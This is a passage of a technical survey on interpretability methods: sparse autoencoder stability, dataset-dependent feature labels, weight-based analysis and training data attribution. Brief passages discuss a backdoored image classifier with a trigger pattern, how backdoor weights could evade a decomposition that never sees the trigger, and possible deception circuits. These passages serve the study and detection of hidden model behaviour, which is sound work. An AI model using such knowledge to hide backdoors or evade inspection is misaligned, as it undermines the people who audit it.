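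In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, using the same text in the same order. They counted how often each feature reappeared across runs, treating a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. About 52% of the features reappeared in nearly every run and 10% in almost none. The stable features accounted for most of the SAEs' ability to reproduce the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones mostly responded to things like word fragments and punctuation.

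The unstable features together occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. The SAEs seem to have found the same region but divided it differently. We would expect this if, for example, several features lie in one plane, which many pairs of axes describe equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 80 independent features and 20 that shared a plane. SAEs found the independent features almost every time, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

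When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though automatic interpretation could still give high scores. Stability therefore reveals a difference between trained and random networks that the scores miss. But it can't distinguish features of the activations from features of the model in Chughtai and colleagues' sense, because an SAE trained on the coloured shapes could find the same four composites in every run.

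### Labels that depend on where one looks

To label a feature, people usually run a large collection of text through the network, sort the passages by how strongly they activate the feature, and look for what the top ten or twenty have in common. The label therefore depends on the collection. For example, a feature that detects animals in general will look like a livestock detector if it is tested only on photographs of farms.

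Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that a neuron can seem to represent different things depending on the text used to study it. They recorded the last-layer activations of BERT, a 2018 Google language model, for about 625,000 sentences from four collections, then looked at which sentences activated individual neurons most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with the date of an event, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Each of these collections alone would have suggested a clear but different label.

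Two annotators then labelled 25 random neurons, 33 random directions and 29 random sets of sentences, without knowing whether a set was top-ranked or chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the random sets. The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by geometry. The four collections occupy different regions of activation space, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from a different place in each. Neighbouring sentences tend to be about similar things, so the group furthest out will seem to share a topic. Annotators also sometimes saw patterns that weren't there. Some directions did have a consistent meaning, however. For about a quarter of the pairs of neurons and words, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with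 the neuron's activation in a single collection. This held in all four collections for only 1.9% of the pairs, still far more than chance would produce.

These were raw neurons and random directions in an old model, and a feature that is active on few inputs may be easier to identify. But researchers still label such features the same way. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies of SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and rated a label based only on selected top examples as weak evidence. They want labels to predict activations on new passages, including passages chosen to resemble the feature's examples but lack the labelled property.

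With images, researchers can look for what activates a neuron without searching a dataset. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes optimising an image to activate the neuron, much as Carter and colleagues later did for the averages in their atlas. This can separate what activates the neuron from things that merely accompany it in photographs. In one example, the optimised image made a neuron seem to detect the tops of dogs' heads. Further images, generated to differ from one another, had no eyes and suggested that the neuron responded to fur. Photographs that activated the neuron confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

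But optimised images also depend on data. Without constraints, the method produces fine-grained, meaningless patterns that strongly activate the neuron but never occur in photographs. Researchers therefore add constraints, such as penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels or requiring the neuron to stay active when the image shifts slightly. The most realistic pictures come from a separate model trained on real photographs, but *Feature Visualization* points out that it may then be unclear whether something in the picture came from the network or from that model. A sensible procedure is to form a hypothesis from optimised images and check it against real photographs, as in the case of the fur.

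### Dictionaries that depend on the training text

The text used to train an SAE also determines which features it learns. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs for Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. One was trained on general web text and the other on conversations with chatbots, with the same size, the same settings and 400 million tokens each. The paper tests how well each SAE can reconstruct the refusal direction, which is the average difference between the model's activations after harmful requests and after harmless ones.

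The web-text SAE needed more than 32 features to approximate the refusal direction better than the chat SAE did with one. The researchers then trained SAEs on the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training. An SAE trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model for this direction.

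This is probably because harmful requests are rare in web text, and an SAE with about 32,000 features reduces its loss more by using those features for common things. The model may therefore represent a property even if the dictionary has no feature for it. The experiment used one small model and trained only one SAE on each dataset. This is a real weakness because SAEs vary so much between seeds, but a gap of 32 features to one is large.

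More text of the same kind also helps, but slowly. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of Gemma 2 2B's activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the 500-million-token SAE, but only 2% of its features closely matched one of that SAE's features. Training on 50 million tokens raised this to 29%. Selecting unusually varied activations for training usually improved the automatic interpretation scores but made the SAE's reconstructions less accurate, even though the network was unchanged.

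Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, tried to remove the outside data by training SAEs on text generated by the model itself. They suspected that text unlike the model's own training data leads to spurious features. In Pythia 2.8B, which was not trained to follow instructions, 29% of the features reappeared with a different seed when SAEs were trained on the model's own text, compared with 13–22% for instruction datasets. But ordinary web text gave more stable features than the model's own text in most of the five models they tried. A model's own samples are also still a dataset, and they contain few of the rare inputs that a safety researcher might care about.

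Some of the trouble comes from the SAE's objective. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derived conditions that an ideal sparse dictionary must satisfy. One is that no feature is active only when another feature is active. Suppose a dictionary has features for dogs and for greyhounds. A greyhound would activate both, so training can lower the sparsity penalty by making the greyhound feature include everything about dogs and switching the dog feature off for greyhounds. The dog feature then excludes greyhounds, an exception that need not correspond to anything in the network. Dorrell found that real SAEs satisfy the conditions on the dataset they were trained on and increasingly violate them on more distant datasets.

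*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered. Features that worked on one dataset transferred inconsistently to others.

### Separating the two sources

If a randomised baseline gives an equally clear feature for the word "Tuesday", the feature isn't evidence that training produced anything. But the trained network may still use that feature, since a model that answers questions about dates has to recognise the word. A feature that appears only after training may be unused, because later layers may not use some of the changes training makes to how the inputs are arranged.

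Testing a label on a second dataset takes little work and can expose mistaken labels like the ones for neuron 221. A correct label can also fail this test, since a feature for refusing harmful requests, for example, may rarely be active on encyclopaedia articles. Passing is stronger evidence for the label when the datasets are very different, because two samples of web text share most of their peculiarities.

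Causal intervention comes closest to testing whether the network uses a feature. Researchers change a feature's entry from z to z′, adjust the activation and observe the output. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend replacing h with

h + D(z′ − z),

where D is the matrix of dictionary directions. This changes only the chosen feature and keeps whatever part of the activation the SAE failed to copy. Replacing h with the SAE's edited copy would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of the copying errors.

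An edit can still change the output as expected if the network doesn't normally use the edited feature. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a direction with two parts, one that tracked a concept but had no connection to the output and one that affected the output but was normally inactive. Editing along the direction carried the signal from the first part to the second and changed the answer through a route that the network did not otherwise use. Conversely, deleting a feature that the network does use may change nothing if the network computes the same thing elsewhere.

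The coloured shapes are a harder case because the edit works as intended. Turning off "red square" and turning on "blue square" subtracts the red direction from the activation and adds the blue one. Changing red to blue with separate colour features makes the same adjustment, so the output is the same under both dictionaries. Someone could find out that the network reads colour separately only by making the same change for circles and checking whether it has the same effect. This is easy with two colours and two shapes, for someone who already suspects the answer. In a dictionary with tens of thousands of features, nobody knows in advance which ones to combine, which is one reason Apollo Research turned to decomposing the weights instead.

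## Reading a network from its weights

A network's weights are the same whatever inputs it receives, so an explanation built from them might avoid mixing facts about the network with facts about the data. In the example of the curve, the step that adds x and y has weights (1, 1), which do not reflect that y always equals x² in the data. Such an explanation is hard to build because useful networks have millions or billions of weights, and a single weight rarely means anything by itself.

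### Looking at the weights directly

In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare reading a network's weights to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where one has the machine instructions but not the variable names. They studied InceptionV1, the image classifier from the activation atlas. The weights between two of its layers form an array with four dimensions: horizontal position, vertical position, input neuron and output neuron. For any pair of neurons, one from each layer, the weights form a small grid that shows where activity in the earlier neuron raises or lowers activity in the later one.

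The grid is hard to interpret without knowing what the two neurons respond to. Voss and colleagues label each neuron with an image optimised to activate it, much as a variable name labels a value in a program. With these labels, one can see that a car detector's weights favour windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The method never runs a dataset through the network, but it does need a person to recognise what the images show.

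Weights are harder to follow across several layers. Researchers often multiply the weight matrices together and ignore the nonlinear steps between them. This fails for neurons that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture in either direction. A fine-texture neuron two layers back excites such a detector in some images and inhibits it in others. These effects cancel in the multiplied weights, so the two neurons appear unconnected.

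In language models, large weights can also be irrelevant. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions for a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, so the directions for unrelated tokens overlap. The researchers multiplied the matrices to get a direct weight from each input token to each possible next token. The largest weight from "IN" was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. When the model completes ACETYLCHOLINE, this weight only makes the prediction worse.

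To find out which weights matter, the researchers estimated each one's effect on the output over about 537 million tokens of training text. The "utions" weight had about a thousandth of the effect of the most effective weights from "IN". Some large weights were useful, such as those connecting a feature for Chinese text to Chinese characters, but size alone did not reliably separate useful weights from harmful ones.

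The "utions" weight is still a fact about the network, and it raises the score for "utions" whenever "IN" appears in the input. It does little harm because other parts of the network outweigh its effect on ordinary text. The researchers could call it interference only because they knew which inputs actually occur.

### Layers designed for algebra

Much of the trouble comes from the nonlinear step in each layer, so one option is to change the layer. A bilinear layer multiplies two linear functions of its input instead. With weight matrices W and V, it computes

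g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx),

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, show that for any chosen output direction, the result is xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix with one number for each pair of inputs. Its eigenvectors eᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ then give

xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ (eᵢ · x)².

In the smallest case, one row of W is (1, 0) and the matching row of V is (0, 1), so the output is x₁x₂. The eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues ½ and −½, and the formula becomes

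x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

This is true for every input, including inputs unlike anything in training. The method takes only the weights and an output direction, and it computes an exact answer without fitting anything.

For a network that classifies handwritten digits, Pearce and colleagues used the direction for each digit and drew the eigenvectors as images. Only a few eigenvalues were large, and their eigenvectors showed recognisable strokes, such as the top bar of a 5. In networks trained without added noise, some eigenvectors depended on stray pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. The researchers used these eigenvectors to construct a mask without running the network, and the mask caused misclassifications.

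Another test used a puzzle in which a network accepts a digit if it resembles either a secret picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. The leading eigenvector was the secret picture. Earlier solvers, who worked on an ordinary network, had needed the dataset and a hint.

In deeper networks, the algebra explains how a layer computes a feature, but the choice of features still depends on a dataset. The outputs of a middle layer have no ready-made names, so for language models of up to 335 million parameters, Pearce and colleagues took output directions from SAEs they had trained on activations from text. Two eigenvectors were enough to approximate most of these SAE features well when the features were active.

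Developers also have to build or convert their networks to use such layers. In a small language model, Pearce and colleagues found bilinear layers about 6% less data-efficient than a standard alternative. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) also reports that they perform worse in some settings, and proposes a modified layer to close the gap. Research on the approach is still limited, and *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, discusses only three substantive works on interpretability.

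The best argument so far for reading a network from its weights comes from comparing networks. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) calculate the similarity of two networks of this type from their weights. They trained a classifier on photographs of house numbers, then continued training to add a backdoor that made the network answer 9 when an image had a small black diamond in the corner. The backdoor worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 81%.

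They then measured how sharply each similarity score separated the versions before the backdoor from those after it. Comparing outputs on clean images gave a separation of 0.09. The weight-based score gave 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the output for 9. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but this requires knowing the trigger.

This score needs no images, but it assumes a distribution of inputs. It equals the average agreement between the two networks' outputs on Gaussian random noise, suitably scaled. If the score is 1, the networks compute the same function up to a positive factor, but the choice of noise affects how much other differences lower the score. Computing the score also requires an earlier version of the network, which someone inspecting a suspicious network may not have.

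### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition is meant for ordinary networks. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and split it into component vectors that add up to the original. Each component should be simple, spanning few layers and few directions, and each input should need as few components as possible. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in one component, deleting that component should change the network's answers about the sky and leave unrelated answers unchanged.

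The method has changed quickly:

| Version | What each part is | How it finds the parts in use | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based, January 2025 | a vector as long as all the weights | estimates each part's effect from gradients and keeps the top few | toy models |
| Stochastic, June 2025 | a rank-one piece of one weight matrix | learns to predict which pieces it can remove, and tests random removals | toy models |
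| Adversarial, 2026 | a rank-one piece of one weight matrix | also searches for the most damaging removals | language model, 67 million parameters |

A rank-one piece measures its input along one direction and writes the result along another. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, adopted these pieces because storing a whole copy of the network for each component took too much memory.

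*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduces the adversarial version. For each token, an auxiliary network gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1. The method multiplies each piece by a number between g and 1, so a piece with g = 1 stays intact and one with g = 0 may shrink or vanish. Training lowers the importances while keeping the output close to the original, both for random multipliers and for multipliers chosen to do as much damage as possible.

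Removing any combination of unimportant pieces must leave the output unchanged. If two pieces push the output in opposite directions and cancel, both must count as important, because deleting only one would change the output even though deleting both would not.

This requirement also discourages the kind of mistake an SAE makes with the curve. If a decomposition had a separate piece for each short stretch of data, with only one marked as important at a time, some of the others would stay switched on in the tests, and their sum would spoil the output. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number in use for transcoders grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

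The main experiment decomposed the 28 million parameters outside the token embeddings into pieces. About 10,000 pieces were in use, with an average of 205 per token. Many had a recognisable role, such as responding to "and", "or" and "but". Most pieces in the attention layers examined spanned several heads.

The decomposition is still rough. Keeping only the pieces of nonzero importance raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. A longer search for damaging removals could also wreck the output by deleting only pieces marked as unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because an adversary can exploit small amounts of noise from many unused parts, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

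Almost every step of the method depends on data, except the requirement that the pieces add up to the original weights. Each piece's importance is defined on particular text, and people name the pieces by looking at passages where they matter. Even the paper's "static" measure of how two attention pieces interact takes its sign from their average activations on text. The data therefore affect how the method divides the weights, though they can't change the total.

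Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a decomposition based on a narrower dataset would find only the pieces relevant to that dataset. By the same reasoning, the weights behind a backdoor could look unimportant if the text used for the decomposition never contained the trigger.

A reader of their forum post on the method raised the opposite worry, that it depends on each piece mattering for only a few tokens, whereas a circuit for deception might be active much of the time. The reply was that the method had found a pair of pieces that direct attention to the previous token and are used on nearly every token. But several circuits that are all active on every token would be hard to separate.

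### Nudging the activations

Stefan Heimersheim, who helped develop the first version of parameter decomposition, has argued for a less demanding test that uses very little data. The test nudges an activation in some direction and measures how much the later layers respond. If they respond more than to a random nudge of the same size, that direction may have a special role in the network. In the network that computes x + y, a nudge along (1, 1) changes the output but a nudge along (1, −1) does not, whether or not the starting point lies on the curve.

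A researcher whom Heimersheim mentored tried this on language models, fitting the responses with an L_p norm. For a nudge with parts a and b along two directions, this norm is

(|a|^p + |b|^p)^(1/p).

With p = 2 it is ordinary length, which treats all directions alike. The fit gave a p of about 2.3 for SAE directions and for directions people use to steer a model's behaviour, while random directions and those from PCA did not stand out. The effect is modest, since at p = 2.3 a nudge split evenly between two directions counts as about 4% shorter than a nudge of the same ordinary length along one of them.

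Based on toy models, Heimersheim expects a model's true features to have higher p, and hopes that a reliable list of active features would show most of what the model is representing, even without a full account of its circuits. But a search for the directions with the highest p finds pathological ones, so p can't yet identify features by itself. The test is also not entirely data-free, since its starting activation comes from an input and its SAE directions come from a corpus.

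Critics doubted that the true features are directions in activation space. Suppose a model places a thousand animals in a space of fifty attributes. Some circuits may look up facts about elephants, while others read size or furriness from the same activation. The model would use both the animal directions and the attribute directions, but adding them all up would count the activation twice.

Another objection was that a network may respond to structure left over from earlier in training, or even from its random starting weights. Heimersheim agreed that no network is free of such structure, but was unsure whether this would be a serious problem. An untrained network could again serve as a baseline.

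### What the inputs stand for

One reply to Chughtai and colleagues was that even if all these technical problems were solved, no one could tell from the weights whether a network is safe, because the same weights can be harmless on one kind of input and harmful on another.

Suppose a classifier computes w·x with w = (1, −1) and accepts an input if the result is above zero. The result is x₁ − x₂, so it accepts (5, 3) and rejects (3, 5), and adding 10 to both numbers never changes the decision. This describes the arithmetic completely, and no dataset could improve the description. But nobody can tell from it what the two numbers represent, and so what the classifier is deciding.

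Suppose a pump releases insulin, which lowers blood sugar, whenever the classifier accepts. If x₁ is the patient's measured blood sugar and x₂ is the target, the pump releases insulin when blood sugar is too high. A pump with the same weights, but with x₁ as the target and x₂ as the measurement, releases insulin when blood sugar is already too low, which can kill the patient.

The computation and its interpretation need different evidence. The weights show what the network computes and, for a network this simple, they show it for every possible input. Pearce and colleagues hope that similar analysis could eventually prove limits on what a layer can output, which no finite set of tests can do. Interpreting the computation requires knowing what the inputs and outputs are connected to. Even a purely behavioural question, such as how often the pump will release insulin, depends on which inputs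 occur.

This information can also come from outside the training data. A language model comes with a vocabulary that links each input number to a piece of text, and an image classifier's inputs have known positions in a picture. That let people recognise the secret 1 and notice that "utions" was an odd continuation of "IN". They needed to know English or what a 1 looks like, but not which examples the network had seen.

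The weights of a large network keep traces of its training data, and these might supply the names. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights to see what it taught the model. But training preserves information only to the extent that it helps with the task, and structure without labels can fit several subjects. For example, twelve points on a circle could represent the months, the hours on a clock or the notes of the chromatic scale.

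It is also hard to tell from a network's weights what it should have learned but didn't. The pump doesn't account for whether the patient has just eaten. Nothing in (1, −1) indicates that a third input is missing, and someone would have to know about diabetes to notice the omission.

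## Tracing behaviour and internal structure back to training examples

A network's weights don record which training examples shaped them, so training data attribution tries to estimate how the network would differ if particular examples had been missing or had counted for more. The direct method is to leave out an example, retrain and compare the two networks. Doing this for each of a million examples would take a million training runs, so most methods estimate the difference from a single trained network.

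### Leaving out one point

A simple case is a line through the origin, y = wx, fitted to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6). Least squares gives w = Σxy / Σx² = 23/14, or about 1.64. The first two points lie exactly on the line with w = 1, so removing the third point lowers the fitted w to 5/5 = 1.

The influence function, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought from robust statistics to neural networks in 2017, estimates this change without refitting. At the fitted weight, the slopes of the three points' losses add up to zero, because otherwise moving w could lower the total loss. Removing a point with slope g leaves a total of −g, so w has to move until the total is zero again. If the total slope changes by H (the curvature of the total loss) for each unit that w moves, w has to move by g/H.

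With a loss of ½(wx − y)² per point, the slope is x(wx − y) and the curvature is x². For the third point, g = 3 × (4.93 − 6) = −3.21, and H = 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. The estimated change in w is −3.21/14 = −0.23, which gives w = 1.41.

| Point removed | w after refitting | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| (2, 2) | 1.90 | 1.83 |
| (3, 6) | 1.00 | 1.41 |

The estimate is almost perfect for the first point but poor for the third, because the formula still includes the removed point's curvature. The third point contributes 9 of the total of 14. With the correct curvature of 5, the movement would be −0.64, which gives exactly 1.00. An influence function is a derivative. It measures the effect of giving an example slightly less weight, then extends that effect in a straight line to zero weight. This works worst for the most influential examples, which are usually the ones people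 want to find.

### Estimates for large networks

In a network, g becomes a list of slopes, one per weight, and H becomes the Hessian, a table with a row and a column for every weight. One more factor turns the change in the weights into a change in behaviour. Removing example z changes the loss on a query q, such as a sentence the network completed, by about

∇ℓ(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z),

where ∇ℓ is the list of slopes for one example. A positive result means that the loss would have been higher without z, so z helped.

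For a model with a billion weights, H would have 10¹⁸ entries. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to avoid computing it in full. Gradient similarity leaves H out and scores a training example by how closely its gradient aligns with the query's. TrackStar replaces H with a matrix estimated from compressed gradients. K-FAC treats layers separately and builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices.

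The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that H has an inverse. Developers rarely train networks to a minimum, and many weight changes leave the loss flat, so H may have no inverse. For example, with the two-weight loss a²b² used earlier to explain the local learning coefficient, every entry of H is zero at the origin, so H has no inverse there. Researchers can modify H to make it invertible, but Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which these modifications changed what the formula estimates, so it no longer approximated the effect of leaving an example out.

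### How well the estimates predict retraining

The usual test of a data attribution method is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain the network many times, each time leaving out a different random subset of the training data. For each query, they compare the retrained networks' actual losses with the losses the method predicted. The score is the rank correlation between the two, averaged over queries, so a score of 1 means the method ranked the retrained networks correctly for every query.

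Part of the difference between two training runs comes from chance, as in the bracket task, and no method can predict that part from the data alone. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) therefore hold the starting weights and the order of the examples fixed, and ask how one specific network would have turned out with different data.

Their method, MAGIC, also avoids the Hessian. Training is a long series of small updates, and each example's weight directly affects the updates that use it. MAGIC works backwards from the final loss through every update, adding up how a small change in each example's weight would have affected that loss. This gives the exact derivative for the actual training run, whether or not the run reached a minimum. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the test on new networks and tried to reduce the computing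 resources the method needs.

| Network | Data removed | Exact derivative | Cheaper estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 1% | 0.96 | 0.25 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| Gemma 2B, fine-tuned | 1% | 0.97 | no better than chance | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| Image classifier | 1% | 0.91 | 0.45 | Chen, Golubovic and colleagues |
| Image classifier | 5% | 0.78 | 0.37 | Chen, Golubovic and colleagues |
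| 92-million-parameter language model, fine-tuned | 1% | 0.995 | 0.55 | Chen, Golubovic and colleagues |

The exact derivative takes three to five times as much compute as training the network, and it needs a separate backward pass for every query. The lower-compute estimates in the first two rows come from established approximations, including a version of K-FAC. Those in the other rows come from a method called SPELL, which runs each backward pass on a mixture of queries and works out the individual scores afterwards. With 100 passes for 500 queries, SPELL reached about half of the exact method's score.

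These results for the exact method are excellent but cover a narrow case. For the language models, the researchers attributed only the fine-tuning, so the scores don't measure the influence of the far larger body of text from which the models first learned. MAGIC also requires a smooth training process, in which a small change to the data has a proportionate effect. A network that could settle on either of two rules may not meet this requirement, because a slight change to the data might switch it from one rule to the other.

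Random removals are also an easier test of the method than deliberate ones, because a random 1% of the data rarely contains all the examples that matter for a query. Someone who uses attribution will want to remove exactly those examples, and even an exact derivative gives 1.41 for the third point on the line. Ilyas and Engstrom found that the predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%. For the approximations that are practical on large language models, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which scores only weakly matched the real effect of deleting examples or giving them more weight.

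Groups of examples are also difficult to score, because a group's score is normally the sum of its members' scores, and that sum can be wrong. Suppose the dataset for the line contains (3, 6) twice, so that w is 1.78. Removing one copy lowers w by only 0.14, because the remaining copy partly makes up for the loss. Removing both lowers w by 0.78, nearly three times what the sum predicts. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) also criticises additive scores for mishandling near-duplicates, which are common in web text.

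Checking these results by retraining takes a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to grammar, reports about 5,700 GPU-hours for that step.

### Looking for the source of a fact

People who use attribution often want to read the top-ranked examples and recognise the source of a behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether this works. They trained one small language model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had a given property, then kept the test questions that only the first model got right. For each question, they counted how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set.

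The results depended heavily on the property. The best method reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars" but 30% for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", although a plain keyword search found all the reflexives. Many of the sentences without reflexives were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it links "boy" with "his".

For facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland, the best figure was 35%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences named only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% named both. Some of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23", which the researchers attribute partly to a scaling step that favours very short texts.

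Some of this may not be failure, because a sentence that names only Buenos Aires could really have influenced the answer. Removing the sentences that named both things, along with many that named only the rarer one, reduced the Wikipedia model's accuracy on facts its corpus supported by only 3.2 points, from 20.5% to 17.3%. Language models evidently learn a good deal about facts from sentences that do not state them, much as word embeddings can put the months in order without direct evidence about pairs of months.

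In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed that ambiguity by fine-tuning a language model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. The model could have learned a function's value only from the documents about that function. TRAK, a method that compares compressed gradients, found about 90% of the relevant documents when there was one per fact, but less than 10% when there were 50 differently worded ones per fact. The share found by a refined version of K-FAC fell from 70% to 45%.

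They traced much of the trouble to the loss. A document's score is an average over its tokens, and only a few tokens state the fact. By the end of training the model predicts those tokens confidently, so their slopes have almost vanished. If p is the probability that the model gives to the right token, then

slope of the loss = (1 − p) × slope of the negative log-odds,

where the log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)). At p = 0.99 the standard loss keeps a hundredth of the log-odds slope, while at p = 0.5 it keeps half. Tokens that the model has learned well therefore count for very little, and ones it never learned to predict dominate the average.

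Yu and colleagues used the log-odds slopes instead and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. This raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. Using log-odds also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts, where they removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. Removing the documents ranked highest by TRAK cut the model's accuracy by 8% with the standard loss and by 40% with log-odds. For the refined K-FAC, the drop grew from 30% to 46% with both changes. Much of the weakness of earlier results may therefore come from how researchers computed the scores.

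### Tracing a circuit

The query in an influence function can be a quantity other than a loss. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines the score for any behaviour that varies smoothly with the weights, so researchers can also use a quantity inside the network as the query.

The induction circuit is a good target because people already understand what it does. It lets a transformer continue a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a patent contains the words "Prior Art", and "Prior" occurs again later. An attention head in an early layer, the previous-token head, has already marked "Art" as the token that followed "Prior". At the second "Prior", an induction head in a later layer attends to the marked token, "Art", and raises its probability as the next token. The circuit works even for words that never appeared together in training, because it copies from the current text.

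In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) replaced the loss on a query with a measure of how well one attention head performs its function, and counted only the gradients for that head's weights. They applied this to four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, over the part of training in which induction heads form. They then retrained the models, either cancelling the effect of the most influential samples (at most 10% of the total) or duplicating them. Cancelling them delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same to random samples had little effect.

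The most influential samples included repetitive LaTeX and XML, lists from databases, and meaningless strings such as "Aczg" repeated many times. Samples that influenced one induction head also tended to influence the others, but tended to influence other kinds of heads much less.

The influential samples mostly affected how quickly induction heads developed, and none of them was necessary. Models with cancelled or duplicated samples eventually reached similar head scores, and induction heads still developed to some extent when the researchers cancelled a random 95% of the samples.

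Chen, Luo and Pan also report that when induction heads were stronger, the model was better at using earlier text to predict later text. They take this as causal evidence that the heads produce the ability, but acknowledge that the two could have a hidden common cause. For example, repetitive training data could improve both separately. Their scores also leave out indirect effects, so if an example helped form a previous-token head, the scores don't count its contribution to the induction head that depends on it.

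### Susceptibilities

Influence functions start from one trained network. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, instead consider the whole neighbourhood of settings that a Bayesian learner would find plausible, and ask how its average properties change with the data. Let φ be some measurement of the network, and ⟨φ⟩ its average over the posterior, the learner's probabilities for the different settings of the weights. Now mix a small share h of some other data into the data distribution. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average responds:

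χ = (1/nβ) d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, L′ − L).

L is the loss on the original data, L′ is the loss on the added data, n is the number of examples, and β is a constant that controls the width of the posterior. The covariance appears because adding the new data multiplies the probability of each setting by about e^(−nβh(L′ − L)), up to a common factor. Settings with low loss on the new data gain probability, and ⟨φ⟩ rises if φ tends to be high in those settings.

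To study an attention head, Baker and colleagues define φ as the rise in the overall loss when only that head's weights change. The added data can be a single token in its context. For example, if the head has three equally likely settings in which φ is 0, 1 and 2 and the token's loss relative to the average is −1, 0 and 1, the covariance is ⅔ and the susceptibility is −⅔. Changes to the head that raise the overall loss also make the token less likely, so the head probably helps to predict it. A positive susceptibility suggests that the head makes the token harder to predict.

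In practice, researchers estimate the covariance without computing a Hessian. They start from the trained weights and take many small training steps with added noise, while a penalty keeps the weights close to where they started. If the posterior were a narrow bell curve around a single minimum, the covariance would reduce to the influence formula, gradient times inverse Hessian times gradient, apart from a constant. Susceptibilities can therefore describe the flat, irregular neighbourhoods where that formula fails, if the sampling explores them properly.

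The response matrix collects these numbers, with one row for each head and one column for each token in context. A singular value decomposition then writes it as

χ = Σ σ u vᵀ.

Each term pairs a pattern v across the data with a pattern u across the heads, and σ is the strength of the link. Shifting the data along v changes the heads along u. The matrix therefore roughly matches structure in the text to structure in the network.

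Baker and colleagues applied this to a transformer with three million parameters and two layers of eight heads each. The second pattern separated the heads of the induction circuit from the rest and paired them with repeated sequences in the text. This pattern accounted for less than 2% of the variation in either layer, while the first accounted for over 95%. Researchers who didn't already know about the induction circuit might have overlooked it.

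### Choosing data to shape the network

For patterning, Wang and Murfet used the response matrix in reverse. If a small change dh in the data changes the measurements by dμ = χ dh, then the smallest change in the data that produces a desired dμ is

dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that is not square. To strengthen or weaken a single pattern u, one simply gives more or less weight to the tokens in its partner v.

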